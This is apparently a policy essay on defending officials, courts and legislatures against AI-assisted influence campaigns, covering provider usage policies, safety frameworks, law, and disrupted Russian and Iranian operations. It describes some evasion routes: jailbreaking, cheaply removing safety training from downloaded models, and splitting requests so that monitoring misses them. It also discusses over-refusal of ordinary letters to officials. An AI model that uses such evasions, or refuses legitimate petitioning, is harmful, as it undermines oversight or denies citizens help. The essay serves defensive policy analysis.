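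Assistants from different suppliers can still make the same mistake. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after the final stage of training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The families mostly started near the political centre, and all three moved towards the positions of strong Democrats. Assistants that search the web can also find the same planted page. Comparing assistants from different suppliers would therefore not reveal a slant or a source they share.

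Institutions can detect some shared slants by testing. A court could take old cases, swap which party makes which argument, and count how often the assistant's assessment changes when it should not. A legislature could do the same with bills from opposing parties. The institution would have to repeat the tests whenever the supplier changed the model, so the contract should require notice of changes. It should also give the institution a right to see the assistant's standing instructions. Even thorough tests could miss an assistant altered to behave differently on one subject, such as emergency powers.

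Someone must also decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models. Supporters can point to the liberal lean that researchers keep finding in these models. But a government that defines neutrality for its suppliers can use the definition to introduce a slant, and the Pentagon's unlawful blacklisting of Anthropic shows that a government may punish a supplier it dislikes. Courts and legislatures would be safer choosing their own suppliers and publishing their own tests of neutrality.

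### Bans for certain decisions

Under a 2025 resolution, Brazilian judges may use AI only as an aid and remain fully responsible for their decisions. The 13 judges in the NCSC interviews took much the same view.

Such a ban leaves most of the risk in place, because an assistant can influence a decision through the summary a judge reads beforehand. A ban on using AI to review filings goes further, and is why the hidden text in Connecticut could not have affected a ruling. But it also loses the time AI saves, which a court with a long backlog may need.

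Bans are hard to enforce as well. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the Senate Judiciary Committee's chairman that staff had used AI to help draft them. In Neals's case, an intern had used ChatGPT against the rules of his chambers. The lawyers in the cases spotted the errors because the rulings included invented quotations or misstated facts. A ruling with accurate quotations and a slanted choice of precedents would have been much harder to catch.

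A narrower rule would be easier to follow. Officials could use assistants freely for routine work but would have to read the original text themselves before authorising force, suspending an election or voting on emergency powers. South Korea's martial law decree of December 2024 was about a page long, so legislators voting on it did not need a summary.

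## Restricting AI systems from running influence campaigns aimed at officials

Rules for officials' own AI assistants don't cover the AI systems that outsiders use to target those officials. Providers can refuse to help with influence campaigns, monitor for them and close the accounts involved, and governments can ban some of these campaigns. But the same model may help a farmer write to a senator and a plotter approach a judge, and the two requests can look alike.

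### Where to draw the line

A workable restriction would cover attempts to change a named official's decision by planning a bribe or threat, hiding who is speaking or paying, or searching the official's private life for leverage. Applied to typical requests, it might work like this:

| Request to an AI system | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help me write to my senator about a farm bill | Help | Ordinary petitioning |
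| Adapt our association's letter to 100 legislators' voting records | Help, with the association's name on each letter | Legislators can take the source into account |
| Summarise a judge's published rulings for a legal brief | Help | The other side will see the brief and can answer it |
| Write to a judge privately about a pending case | Refuse, and explain how to file with the court | Private contact is improper even if honest |
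| Write as 50 constituents who don't exist | Refuse | It invents public support |
| Suggest a job for a senator's husband that would win her vote | Refuse | It plans an inducement |

Neither the number of messages nor the amount of tailoring is a good test by itself of whether to restrict an influence campaign. A hundred signed letters can be legitimate, and a single anonymous message could be disastrous if it tells a general that every other commander has joined a coup.

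Profiling is the hardest case because a reporter looking for conflicts of interest and a blackmailer looking for debts may both search a judge's financial disclosures. A provider could allow the search but refuse to work out how to use the results against the judge.

A careful user can also split the work into requests that each look innocent. He might ask on Monday for a summary of a judge's rulings, on Tuesday for a list of her family's business interests, and on Wednesday for a friendly letter offering her brother a consultancy. To see the pattern, the provider would have to examine the whole account, which means monitoring its customers' political and legal conversations.

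### The companies' usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, ban lobbying outright, along with political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has no general ban on lobbying, but it forbids users from concealing who sponsors messages "intended to influence public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers". The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms.

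Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed on 17 December 2024, does not mention lobbying. Neither does Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3.1, a model released for download in July 2024. Developers who use Meta's newer models through its online service must follow a separate policy, according to August 2026 terms reproduced by ConductAtlas.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3.1) |
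|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Banned but not defined | Allowed if the sponsor is not hidden | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Profiling | No profiling from private or sensitive data without permission | No dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm | No tracking without consent | No use of private data without the legal right |
| False identity | No impersonation | No impersonation or fake personas | No impersonation meant to deceive | No passing off output as human |
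| Manipulation | Banned | Banned if it distorts behaviour by impairing decisions | Only deception banned | Only deception banned |
| Exceptions | Case by case | Tailored government contracts | Substantial public benefit | US national security agencies, since November 2024 |

OpenAI's ban is the broadest and the least clear. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use OpenAI's models for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use the models to decide which message each voter gets, or to write individualised messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one.

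OpenAI's policy page does not define lobbying. If OpenAI treated lobbying like campaigning, it would allow one letter to a senator but not 100 tailored letters. The policy itself sets no such threshold, though, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT for help with a letter opposing a housing bill may be breaking it.

Anthropic's policy is closer to the line suggested above because it bans concealment, not lobbying. It bans hiding the sponsor of even a single message, and separately bans sending officials automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin. Its rule on dossiers is narrower because it depends on intent to harass or harm, which someone who profiles a senator to learn what favour she would welcome may not have. The policy's general ban on illegal activity would still cover a bribe. An earlier version also banned campaign targeting based on individual profiles, but the current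 text does not.

### Principles for the models themselves

Besides usage policies, which tell customers what they may do, OpenAI and Anthropic publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) lets a model write persuasive political content for a general audience but not content meant to manipulate the views of specific people or groups. In OpenAI's own products, customisation may not override the firmer rules. OpenAI encourages but does not require outside developers to take the same approach in products they build on its models.

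Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, deals more directly with illegitimate power. Like Forethought's report, it notes that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate. It says Claude should think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. Google's usage policy contains no rule about seizing power.

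These principles help less when the user's purpose is unclear. For example, a president's aide who asks which senators might support an emergency decree is doing normal political work, but the model has no way to determine whether the president will obey a court that strikes the decree down.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a company's plan for testing whether its models have dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. OpenAI's first, a beta released in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, and models acting autonomously. A model at the highest risk level for persuasion could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

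OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The company explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would prioritise risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

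Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators, or as one for its usage rules. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category. He had considered its inclusion one of the old framework's best features because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

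OpenAI's criteria fit mass persuasion poorly, since public opinion usually shifts slowly and can shift back. They fit targeted influence on gatekeepers better, because a vote by a few legislators to suspend the courts does immediate harm that may be very hard to undo. Measuring this influence remains a problem, since no company can test its models on real generals deciding whether to join a coup.

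Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A vote on emergency powers seems to be such a situation, though Google judges how much harm counts as severe.

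OpenAI later addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to comply with Californian and European law. The framework sets three tiers of ability for each of the other risks it covers but none for manipulation, so it sets no level of manipulative ability that would delay a model's release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

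### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. The ban applies if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, materially distorts someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

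An AI system that sends a colonel false reports of gunmen in parliament could meet all these conditions, particularly if people die when his troops go in. An accurate argument tailored to a legislator's values probably would not. A plain offer of money probably would not either, because the legislator understands the offer. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include a government's system for influencing its own officers.

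The Act puts stricter duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on *high-risk* systems. These systems include tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law, and systems meant to influence how people vote in elections and referendums. The Act has no high-risk category for systems meant to influence a judge's ruling or a legislator's vote. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027.

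Separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta rejected. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it defines to include targeting high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations.

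OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as its public summary under the code, defines the risk more loosely. It mentions election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes, but not decision-makers. A company that follows this narrower wording could assess how its model might affect millions of voters without considering how it might affect an individual decision-maker, such as a general.

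### US state law and free speech

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. It focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Someone could use an AI influence campaign to gain control of a supreme court without reaching either threshold.

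Other state laws cover parts of the problem. Since 2019 California has banned bots that hide what they are to influence a vote in an election, but the ban doesn't cover votes in a legislature. The state's new law against falsely claiming that a person contacted an agency covers campaigns that invent constituents, but not those that only hide their sponsors. Since January 2026 Texas has banned AI systems that someone deliberately designs or deploys to encourage people to commit crimes. That could apply to a system built to talk officers into taking bribes, but not to one that argues that an unlawful decree is lawful.

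The First Amendment limits how far states can restrict these campaigns. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it restricted too much protected speech. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), but in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) it upheld a law requiring paid lobbyists to identify their clients. So a state could probably require a paid AI campaign to name its sponsor, but courts would be unlikely to uphold a ban on sending legislators AI-written arguments.

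The First Amendment does not bind private providers, so they can refuse requests that a state could not forbid. This makes their policies a stronger tool than state law, but it also lets a few companies decide what help citizens get in petitioning their government.

### Whether models refuse

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics. One AI model played a person who firmly doubted a statement, and the model under test had to change that person's mind. A third model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade. The test counted attempts rather than successes because even a failed attempt shows that a model is willing to try. Many models often tried, and *jailbreaking*, which means wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, could make them more willing.

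Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier. In 2026 Anthropic tested newer ones with 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests for misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent.

Anthropic wrote both the policy and the test, and the requests concerned elections rather than officials. Anthropic counted help with campaign content as appropriate, whereas OpenAI bans much of that work at scale. Chen and colleagues recorded only one refusal to persuade on ordinary policy questions. These results suggest that models can learn to refuse openly harmful requests but will usually agree to argue about an ordinary bill. A covert campaign aimed at a legislator may need only those arguments.

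A refusal may also send the user elsewhere. In February 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warned that such operators may use different companies' models at different stages of their work.

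### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert campaigns, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators of the Russian campaign ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research group studying the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. The campaign mainly attacked Ukraine's reputation but also tried to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

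The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to create fake leaked documents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the highest level of any it had disrupted. The Iranian operators posed as seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

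The campaigns were aimed mostly at the public, but one may have reached a legislator. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes internal reports in which the operatives claimed to have prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. The operatives had reason to exaggerate to their bosses, and a response does not mean the member changed a vote. OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

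A model that refused to write propaganda would have done little to stop the Russian campaign, because the campaign's staff produced much of the published research themselves. The operators' office work exposed them, because it ran on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could read it. Monitoring caught this work, which refusals would have missed, but only after the campaign had spread false stories. The operators can also open new accounts or switch to another provider.

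### Developer rules against power grabs

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups proposed that developers adopt rules covering everyone, including heads of state and the developers' own executives. Companies would write a ban on helping with coups into both their models' principles and their terms for government customers. They would also:

- have outside experts audit models for secret loyalties
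- protect models against theft and tampering, including by their own staff
- restrict access to versions without safeguards, so that no individual or small group can use them unchecked
- share information about what their models can do and how they use them.

Usage policies set terms for customers, so they may not restrain the companies that write them. The proposals on internal access address this gap. An executive with a version of the model that never refuses could have it profile the legislators writing an AI bill, and no outside provider would be in a position to notice. Logs that several people can inspect would make this harder to hide.

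Forethought's ban on helping with coups would also miss much targeted influence. It would clearly cover a message falsely telling officers that a coup had already succeeded, but it would be harder to apply to a year of flattering newsletters sent to one judge, which might look like marketing until the judge had to rule on an emergency decree. Bans on hidden sponsors would help more with the newsletters because they don't require anyone to foresee a coup.

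### Models that anyone can download

A provider's usage rules work only while the provider runs the model. Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer see what they do with it or cut off their access. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 prohibits users from passing off the model's output as human, but Meta can enforce this only if it learns of a violation.

Users can also remove a downloaded model's refusals. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2's chat models, including the largest, with one graphics processor and less than $200. Persuasion doesn't require the best model either, so a foreign intelligence service would lose little by using a downloaded one.

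Provider rules can still stop less capable users and keep the strongest agents from people who would need them to run a large campaign. But they cannot replace defences that work whatever model the attacker uses, such as calling back a supposed colleague to check their identity or banning gifts from sponsors.

### Exceptions for governments

Governments may be the most dangerous users, and they are also the customers most likely to get exceptions to AI companies' usage policies. OpenAI may exempt approved partners case by case, and gives national security and law enforcement as an example. These partners must still preserve human judgment in high-stakes decisions and may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance or to evade legal oversight. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. Neither company promises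 in its policy to publish the exceptions.

Some exceptions are reasonable. A security service may need to profile foreign agents who are approaching legislators, and a court may want to test its staff with fake messages. But a leader who wanted to pressure judges could also claim to be protecting national security. Companies could at least publish how many exceptions they grant and which restrictions those exceptions lift, and refuse any exception for covertly influencing judges, legislators or officers in the customer's own country.

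A company may be punished for keeping limits on how its AI is used. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon unlawfully blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A rule against helping to pressure judges could provoke the same reaction, so it would be safer in law than in one company's contract. A law would also bind the company's competitors, who could otherwise win the contract by offering fewer limits.

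### Who bears the cost of refusals

Broad refusals can hurt ordinary citizens more than professional lobbyists. If a chatbot declines to write any letter opposing a bill, a lobbying firm can still have it summarise the bill and the committee's voting records, then have an employee write the letter. A tenant with poor English and a night job has the same right to petition, but may have no other way to get the letter written.

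Even a low rate of wrongful refusals would affect many people. If a provider received a million honest requests for letters to officials and refused 0.2 percent of them, it would turn down 2,000 requests. Professionals would learn to reword a refused request, while someone writing to a legislator for the first time might give up.

A requirement to name the sponsor doesn't burden the tenant, who signs her own letter anyway, and falls hardest on clients who are paying to stay hidden. When a request is unclear, a model could ask who is sending the message and who is paying for it, then include the answer in the letter. People can lie, but a false answer would give the provider a clear reason to close the account and could help investigators show that the concealment was deliberate.
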